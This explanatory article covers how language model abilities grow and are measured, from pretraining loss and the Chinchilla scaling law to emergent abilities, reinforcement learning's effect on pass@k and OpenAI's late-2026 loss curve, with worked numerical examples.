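# How fast language models gain new abilities, and how to measure it

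## What it means for a language model to improve

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers release new models every few months and usually describe them as better than the last. This can mean that a new model predicts text more accurately, scores higher on a test, completes a kind of task that no earlier model could do, or does more useful work for its users. A new model may improve a lot in one of these ways and very little in another.

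How fast do a model's abilities grow as its developer adds data and training? How do developers and outside evaluators track that growth? And why does progress seem faster to users, or sometimes slower, than test scores show? These questions became more pressing in 2026, when models that had been useful mainly for writing code and prose began to solve old ciphers and prove new theorems.

### Pretraining, tokens and loss

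Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how a developer produces a base model, which is the model before any later training. The developer starts with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then turns the probability of the token that actually follows into a penalty and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating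 this many times produces the base model.

The average penalty is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. It is the mean of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the four words these invented probabilities:

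| Actual next word | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The penalties add up to 10.13, so the loss is 10.13 / 4, or about 2.53. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 12.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over 12.6 words at every step would have the same perplexity, although this model predicted "like" fairly well and "chocolate" poorly. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. If a later model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.08, with the other three unchanged, the loss would fall to 2.19 and the perplexity to 8.9.

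The same sum measures compression. With logarithms to base 2, the four penalties come to 14.6 bits. Greene explains that a coding program can store a long text in very nearly the number of bits its penalties add up to, if the recipient has the same model to decode it. Ordinary text encoding uses 8 bits for each character, or 184 bits for the chocolate sentence. Such savings are possible only because text has regularities, and this links loss to ability. Some regularities, such as spelling, are shallow, but others are deeper. Text on the web contains calculations like 17 × 24 = 408. A model that has learned only what arithmetic looks like must spread its probability over many plausible numbers, while a model whose weights encode the procedure can put nearly all of it on 408.

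Average loss can hide a large gain in a specific ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard arithmetic problem, and that a model's probability for those answers rises from 0.01 to 0.90. The model goes from nearly always getting these problems wrong to nearly always getting them right, but its average loss falls by only ln(90)/1000, or about 0.0045, which would hardly show on a chart.

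Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss figures also vary with the data and with how a developer splits text into tokens. Equal figures from two companies therefore need not mean equally good models. Greene divides the total bits by the number of bytes in the text, which corrects for differences in tokens but not for the choice of text. Within one company, figures measured on a fixed text can show a trend, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves in late 2026.

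### Reinforcement learning

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes the base model as having a lot of knowledge but being able to do almost nothing with it on command. Developers therefore usually train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well.

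In each round of RL, the model attempts a task, a scoring method gives the attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more probable. The reward can come from human preferences, another AI model acting as judge, or an automatic check, according to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026). Automatic checks suit verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can test quickly. For example, a developer might have a model write sixteen solutions to a programming problem, test them all, and reinforce the three that pass. If none pass, every attempt earns the same reward, so there is nothing to reinforce.

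That limit explains why many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and RL, which focuses mainly on selected mathematics, science and code. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), mid-training prepares the model for RL by teaching it habits that RL can then amplify, such as checking a result, backtracking from a dead end and splitting a problem into parts.

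How much RL adds of its own is disputed. *What Broke & Why* calls it "a sculptor, not a source". Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives RL more weight in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Mowshowitz goes further, saying that a measure confined to pretraining misses at least half the picture.

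The dispute may matter little to users. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and RL raises that to nine in ten, users have a new ability available to them, whichever stage of training produced it. The dispute matters a good deal to anyone who wants to predict a model's abilities from its pretraining loss. If later training mainly draws out abilities acquired in pretraining, a falling loss is an early sign of most of the abilities that will appear, but if RL adds many new ones, two models with equal losses can differ widely in what they can do.

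### Inference compute and the harness

Ability can also grow after training ends if a model uses more inference compute, which is the computation it performs while answering. A reasoning model generates tokens to work through a problem before it writes the visible answer. A developer can increase inference compute by letting the model reason for longer or by running it several times on the same problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation during use. Before that, most had come from larger models and from more data and computation in pretraining.

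The value of repeated attempts depends on what counts as success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The 98% matters to a mathematician looking for a single valid proof, while the 42% matters to an airline whose customers expect the right answer every time. The mathematician benefits only if something can tell the good attempt from the bad ones, so repeated attempts are again more useful for verifiable tasks.

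By itself, a language model takes in text and puts out text, with no memory from one call to the next. It can write a request to search a file or run a program, but the software around it, called the harness, has to carry out the request, return the result to the model and decide when to stop. Some engineers use "harness" only for this loop and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model receives. Here, "harness" means everything except the model, a usage that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes is also common. A model and its harness together make an agent, a system that can act over many steps. Hugging Face adds that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ.

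Testing an agent measures the model and the harness together. A company can raise an agent's score by giving it a better search tool, without changing the model's weights.

### Four kinds of progress

Lower loss is the narrowest kind of progress. It means that a base model predicts a particular body of text better, and it does not reflect gains from RL, inference compute or the harness.

Improvement can mean a higher test score, which reflects every stage that went into building the agent. Evaluators usually obtain the score from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it also reflects the benchmark's flaws. Once scores come near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates good models from better ones. The scoring rule can also be wrong about what counts as a good result. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking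 under an airline's policy. The model used a loophole in the policy to reach a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, and the test counted this as a failure.

A language model can improve by succeeding slightly more often at familiar tasks or by becoming able to do a new kind of task. Programmers sometimes describe the second as a sudden change. In January 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) described models improving incrementally until they cross "an invisible capability line" and can solve much harder coding problems. Such changes are hard to measure partly because it is unclear where one kind of task ends and another begins. Some evaluators avoid this problem by estimating a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a stated probability.

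By progress, most users mean that a model helps people do more useful work, which depends on much besides the model. Staff have to learn what to ask for, and someone has to check the output. A draft that takes an hour to check may save no time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

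An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. A developer releases Model A in September and Model B in December.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the base model on the same text | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| Correct answers on a 500-question benchmark | 470 | 480 |
| Successes in 200 attempts at a long cipher | 1 | 44 |
| Letters an office sends without rewriting, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

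The loss has fallen by only 1%. The number of errors on the benchmark has dropped by a third, from 30 to 20, although this raises the score only from 94% to 96%.

A moderate gain in reliability can make a hopeless task feasible when many steps must all succeed. Suppose a cipher needs fifty correct steps in a row. Model A gets each step right 90% of the time, so it succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts (0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Model B, after additional reinforcement learning, gets each step right 97% of the time, so it succeeds in about 22% (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Real tasks are seldom this simple, since a model can often notice a mistake and go back.

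The office sees no change because the twenty letters its staff rewrite depend on facts in client files, which neither model can open. If the office had instead installed a harness in October that let Model A read those files, the number of letters sent without rewriting might have risen to 95, even with no new model. A codebreaker and an office manager could therefore correctly give opposite accounts of progress over the same three months.

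### Pattern discovery

People often ask language models for things they can already describe. A user might ask for a function that sorts customers by surname, or a polite letter to a landlord, and the training text contains many similar functions and letters. The work may be difficult, but the user knows in advance what a good result looks like.

Pattern discovery means finding a regularity that is not stated in the task and that the person who set the task did not know. An example is deciphering an old letter whose key nobody has. In the simplest case, the writer moved every letter of the alphabet forward by three places, so that E became H. A solver might notice that H is the most common letter in the cipher text, recall that E is the most common in English, try a shift of three, and find that words appear. The general method is centuries old, but the key to this letter is a new finding,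 and the ability to write fluent prose would not be enough to produce it.

The idea is close to some older definitions of intelligence. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026), an account of a text-compression program, cites François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skills, such as learning an unfamiliar game from a few examples. It also describes a view, inspired by Kenneth Stanley's work, that intelligence depends on finding abstractions that make problems easier, such as a reusable rule that connects apparently unrelated cases. Pretraining also finds regularities, but by adjusting the weights over an enormous amount of text. In pattern discovery, the model has to find the regularity while it works on the task, often from very little material.

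The boundary is not sharp. A programmer who asks a model why a program crashes once a week wants code, but also a cause that nobody has found. A puzzle game built for a benchmark does not strictly count as discovery, because its designer wrote the hidden rule. Such games are still useful stand-ins, since the model has to work out the rule and the designer can score the result. Real discoveries have no answer sheet, and some are easier to verify than others. A correct cipher key turns nonsense into readable sentences, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. But a regularity in hospital records may be a coincidence, and it can take years of further data to find out.

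## Training experiments: what more data and training add

A developer can lower a model's loss by making the model larger or by training it on more text. Both use more computation, and a very large model usually costs too much to train twice. To find out what causes an improvement, researchers therefore train a series of smaller models that differ in one respect, such as the amount of text, and measure what changes. Comparing two companies' finished products rarely reveals the cause, because the products differ in many ways at once.

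### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, which is another name for weights. The researchers summarised the final losses in one formula, known as a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the results. E is the loss that an ideal model of the text would still have. It is above zero because most sentences can continue in several ways, so no model can give every next token a probability of 1. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training text. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but more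 and more slowly.

The constants in the original paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots on one of its charts, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the constants too much. The corrected version is:

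L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer trains two models with 10 billion parameters each, one on 100 billion tokens and the other on 1 trillion. The first two terms add up to 1.978 for both models. The data term falls from 0.197 to 0.085 with the extra data, so the loss falls from 2.175 to 2.063, or about 5%. With the original constants, the predicted fall would be 0.145 instead of 0.112.

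Going from 1 trillion tokens to 10 trillion would lower the loss by only another 0.048, and no amount of text could bring the loss of a model this size below 1.978. Keeping the data at 1 trillion tokens and making the model ten times larger would lower the loss by 0.088 for about the same computation. This is why Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing size and data together, in roughly equal proportion.

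They tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 1.974 for Chinchilla and about 2.000 for Gopher, a difference of just over 1%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher's score.

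*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its advice on balancing size and data. The formula is less reliable for predicting the exact loss of a much larger model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it fits the original results well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted. The formula also describes training on fresh text, since Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model on more tokens than their collection held.

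### How a smooth fall in loss can look like a jump

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but users care about its success on tasks, which is much harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to extend scaling laws to task performance as "substantially noisier and less reliable". One difficulty is that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and asked whether further scaling would produce more.

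Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jump usually comes from the scoring. For example, a ten-token answer might earn a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then earns the point with probability p¹⁰. The table shows five invented models, each with half the previous model's loss on the answer tokens.

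| Model | Loss per answer token | Chance that a token is right | Average number right, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 67% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 82% | 8.2 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 90% | 9.0 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 61% |

The average number of correct tokens rises steadily and levels off. The all-or-nothing score stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs steeply. On a test of 100 questions, model 1 would almost certainly get none right and model 2 would get about two, so an evaluator who tested only these two might conclude that the ability was absent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is not strictly true, but they found that real results follow roughly the same pattern.

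"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy appeared to jump with model size, but scoring the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting showed steady improvement. A larger set of questions also showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had listed appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

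This explains the shape of many curves, but the jump can still matter. A program with nine correct lines out of ten may not run. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, and that nobody has shown how to predict it reliably from the smoother one. It also raises the possibility of hindsight bias, since researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after seeing the ability appear.

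### Abilities that appear at a given loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, so a small model with long training could match a large model with short training.

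On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese examination called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that these tests are harder. One of the easier tests asks about an article included in the prompt, while MMLU requires knowledge of the subject.

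To answer the scoring objection, Du and colleagues rescored the two examinations by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually even while the model keeps choosing the wrong one. The threshold remained under this measure. The Brier score, another continuous measure, was already improving before the threshold, but the researchers argue that this does not necessarily mean better answers. They scored the mathematics problems only by whether the final answer was exactly right, so the objection still applies there.

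Loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so the threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to the losses in the Chinchilla example or to the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. The broader finding has held up better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have similar abilities even when their internal designs differ, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. However, the relationship between loss and score differs from task to task, and on some tasks models with lower loss can score worse.

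### What later work has settled

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples, and inside the network during a single training run.

Some of the best evidence comes from training the same small model many times with different random starting weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models this way on addition and tested them on longer numbers. To avoid an all-or-nothing score, it used the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model improves. The results still fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned the skill and one of models that had not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*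 (2026) links such abrupt gains to when a network learns which earlier tokens to attend to. The overall pretraining loss, which averages over many skills, falls smoothly throughout.

If luck partly determines when a skill appears, it may also contribute to a jump in ability between two large models. A company that trains its largest model only once cannot tell whether it did.

Changes inside a network can sometimes give advance warning of a new ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from the public Pythia and OLMo models. It tracked a simple ability, continuing a random sequence that had already appeared once in the same text. To do this, a network first needs a component that looks back at the previous token. In one OLMo model, this component was in place after 1 billion training tokens, but the ability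 first appeared at the checkpoint at 21 billion. In another, the gap was shorter, from 8 billion to 12 billion tokens. In four of five Pythia series, the component gave an earlier warning than the loss did.

These forecasts depended on knowing beforehand which component to look for. Researchers have no comparable list of components for an ability like solving ciphers. The November 2026 review also says researchers don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

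### Data mixtures and transfer from code

All of these comparisons hold the training text constant. Changing the mix can change which abilities a model gains at a given loss. Many developers think that training on code improves reasoning in general, perhaps because code spells out procedures step by step. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that mixing code into pretraining improved logical, scientific and legal reasoning, although a share of code above three-quarters badly hurt performance on questions that depend on factual knowledge. The paper's own experiments, which sorted the training data into finer categories, suggest instead that the gains come more from structured reasoning in the data than from pure code.

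Code in the training data also seems to help with some kinds of reasoning and hurt others. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine mixtures in which code made up 25%, 35% or 45% of the text. For models with 1 billion parameters, more code went with lower scores on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of an everyday event (a correlation of −0.94), and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense (−0.77). Scores on SIQA, which covers social situations, tended to rise (+0.51). Nine mixtures is a small sample, and because a correlation measures how consistent a trend is, even a strong one can go with a small change in scores.

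*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) tested which kinds of data help a model write code by keeping 70% of the training text fixed and varying the rest. On 14 of 27 tasks, models improved detectably when trained on more data for that task. But the kinds of data that taught their own tasks best did not always help most with code. The paper recommends that developers make most of the training text close to the target skill and limit the share of synthetic exercises.

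Transfer is just as uneven in reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse, so a result from one model family may not hold for another. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming, but not at every other task.

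### Watching abilities grow during reinforcement learning

A single RL run can change test scores far more than the slow fall of pretraining loss would suggest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run that started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, and a program rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format. Over 10,400 steps, the model, named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Taking a vote among several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%.

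During the run, the model's answers grew longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped. The final score therefore reflects both more inference compute and better use of it. The test also has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth more than 3 points.

Some gains from reinforcement learning have little to do with reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that in a short run on a small model, most of the improvement came from putting answers in the required format. The researchers then continued training for another 2,000 steps and scored answers leniently, so that format hardly mattered. Accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which was a real gain in reasoning but smaller than the effect of formatting.

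Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for RL. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour's use of one of the chips on which developers train models. Pretraining loss approaches its minimum very slowly, but a success rate cannot go above 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

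R(C) is the success rate after RL computation C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A and B here are different from the constants A and B in the pretraining law.

Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The success rate is about 24% after 200 GPU-hours, 40% after 2,000, 56% after 20,000 and just under 60% after 200,000. The first two tenfold increases each add 16 points, and the third adds 3. A developer who had seen only the first two might expect the gains to continue at the same pace.

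Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the second half. They measured success on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection as the training problems. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. For example, doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A plateau in RL may therefore reflect the method rather than the limits of the base model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, first published in 2024, reports that a much larger model in the same study matched and passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL computation.

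But the forecasts do not extend far. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to two or three times the computation used for fitting, whereas training Chinchilla took nearly 200 times as much as the largest of the nine fixed budgets in one part of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the curve works outside the training subject. They fitted it to 200 steps of their own runs and then trained for 150 more. The predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. A straight line on a logarithmic scale often fitted the early steps as well as the S-shaped curve did, so early results may not show whether a ceiling is near.

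### Does RL add abilities or make them reliable?

The dispute about RL in the previous section depends largely on a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. It shows which problems a model can solve given many tries when k is in the hundreds.

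RL can raise one and lower the other, as an invented test with two problems shows.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem X | 5% | 60% |
| Success rate on problem Y | 1% | 0.01% |
| pass@1, averaged over both | 3% | 30% |
| pass@256, averaged over both | 96% | 51% |

After RL the model is ten times as accurate, but it has almost lost the ability to solve Y.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with the base models they started from, across several families of open models. The RL-trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts at each problem, was small. The base models overtook them as k grew, often when it was in the tens or hundreds. On a test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than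 its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

With hundreds of attempts, a base model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The same reversal appeared in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a solution has to pass a set of tests. However, the starting models in the programming experiments had already had some later training.

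Other experiments also suggest that RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* took 29 problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model with 4 billion parameters alongside its RL-trained version. The base model generated the text, but the researchers used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models differed on the most likely next one. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain from RL on 120 AIME problems. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps, but failed to make a few of the decisions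 about what to do next.

The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and others. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, ProRL found that longer RL training widened the range of problems a model could solve. Later work has found the same effect on particular tasks, mostly ones that base models rarely solve. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports it for Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. Such puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining text than mathematics or code. The same paper found that in mathematics, RL mostly exploited what the base model could already do. Cheng and colleagues found that training Qwen on mathematics raised its pass@1 on BoxNet, a planning task, from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

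A fall in pass@k is also weaker evidence against new abilities than it appears. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. In one of their runs, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

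Chen and colleagues then tracked individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the average showed only the net loss. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had not yet solved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. With many common RL methods, a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to going beyond the base model and proposes a curriculum to address it.

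A rise in pass@k does not prove that RL created a new ability. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. Its chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts is about 0.1%, so a researcher would almost certainly record the problem as unsolvable. If RL raises the rate to one in a hundred, solving the problem will look like a new ability, although RL may only have made a very rare solution more common. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of RL, shifting probability among existing strategies can widen coverage as well as narrow it. In their experiments, 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question, but 16 answers are too few to show that the base model never uses that strategy.

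Researchers also disagree about whether coverage narrows or widens first. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows it and that long training can widen it again. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, saw nearly the reverse in a 1-trillion-parameter model, which first became able to solve more problems and then solved them more reliably.

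The evidence suggests that RL mostly makes success more reliable on mathematics and programming problems that a base model can already solve occasionally. RL can also make it practical to solve problems on which the base model almost never succeeds. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many failed attempts one takes as proof that the base model lacked it.

### What small open models can show

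Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Small open models suit this work because researchers can train the same model many times, change a single factor, inspect every checkpoint and draw a thousand answers to each question. Such experiments can show that something is possible, for example that an ability can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, or that RL can raise accuracy while narrowing coverage. They can also refute general claims, as BoxNet does for the claim that RL always narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

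Training experiments are much less useful for making numerical estimates about the largest models. A loss threshold found with one set of training text does not apply to another, and the effects of RL vary with model size. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that pass@k curves change with model size even within one task, and Tang and colleagues' model with 1 trillion parameters needed fewer examples to learn and reached a higher performance ceiling than one with 104 billion.

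The amount of RL also differs. Khatri and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Cheng and colleagues, by comparison, based most of their findings on runs of 200 steps. A small model's limited gains from a short run don't set an upper limit on what a much larger model could gain from a long one.

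## Developers' records of prediction loss

The companies that train the largest models rarely release the base models, so outside researchers cannot measure the loss of these models themselves and depend on what developers publish. Until recently, developers published very little. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves within two weeks of each other.

### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's curve on 22 November 2026. It covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its internal code, which it had held out of training. Code is more predictable than prose, which is partly why these losses are so much lower than the loss of about 1.97 in the Chinchilla example.

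Pachocki also matched levels of loss with abilities. The losses and abilities below come from a summary by the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The perplexities are calculated from the losses.

| Loss | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki matched with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
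| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Strong mathematics and security work |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving open mathematical problems |

Pachocki drew up this list after OpenAI had seen what the models could do. Nobody had announced beforehand that a model with a loss of 0.76 would solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point about the whole chart. Another problem is that the list pairs the losses of base models with the abilities of finished models.

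According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because he does not name the abilities and 杨 reports that people do not yet have tests for them.

Nobody knows the lowest loss that an ideal model could reach on OpenAI's test text, the constant E in the scaling law, so it is hard to judge how big an improvement is. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a tenth of the avoidable loss (the loss above E) if E were 0.40, but more than a quarter if E were 0.65. 杨 reports that Pachocki thinks small reductions near E could bring very large gains in ability.

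### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's chart in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted a line with a single bend, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

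The ratio of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The steep part of the trend line is based on less than a year of models.

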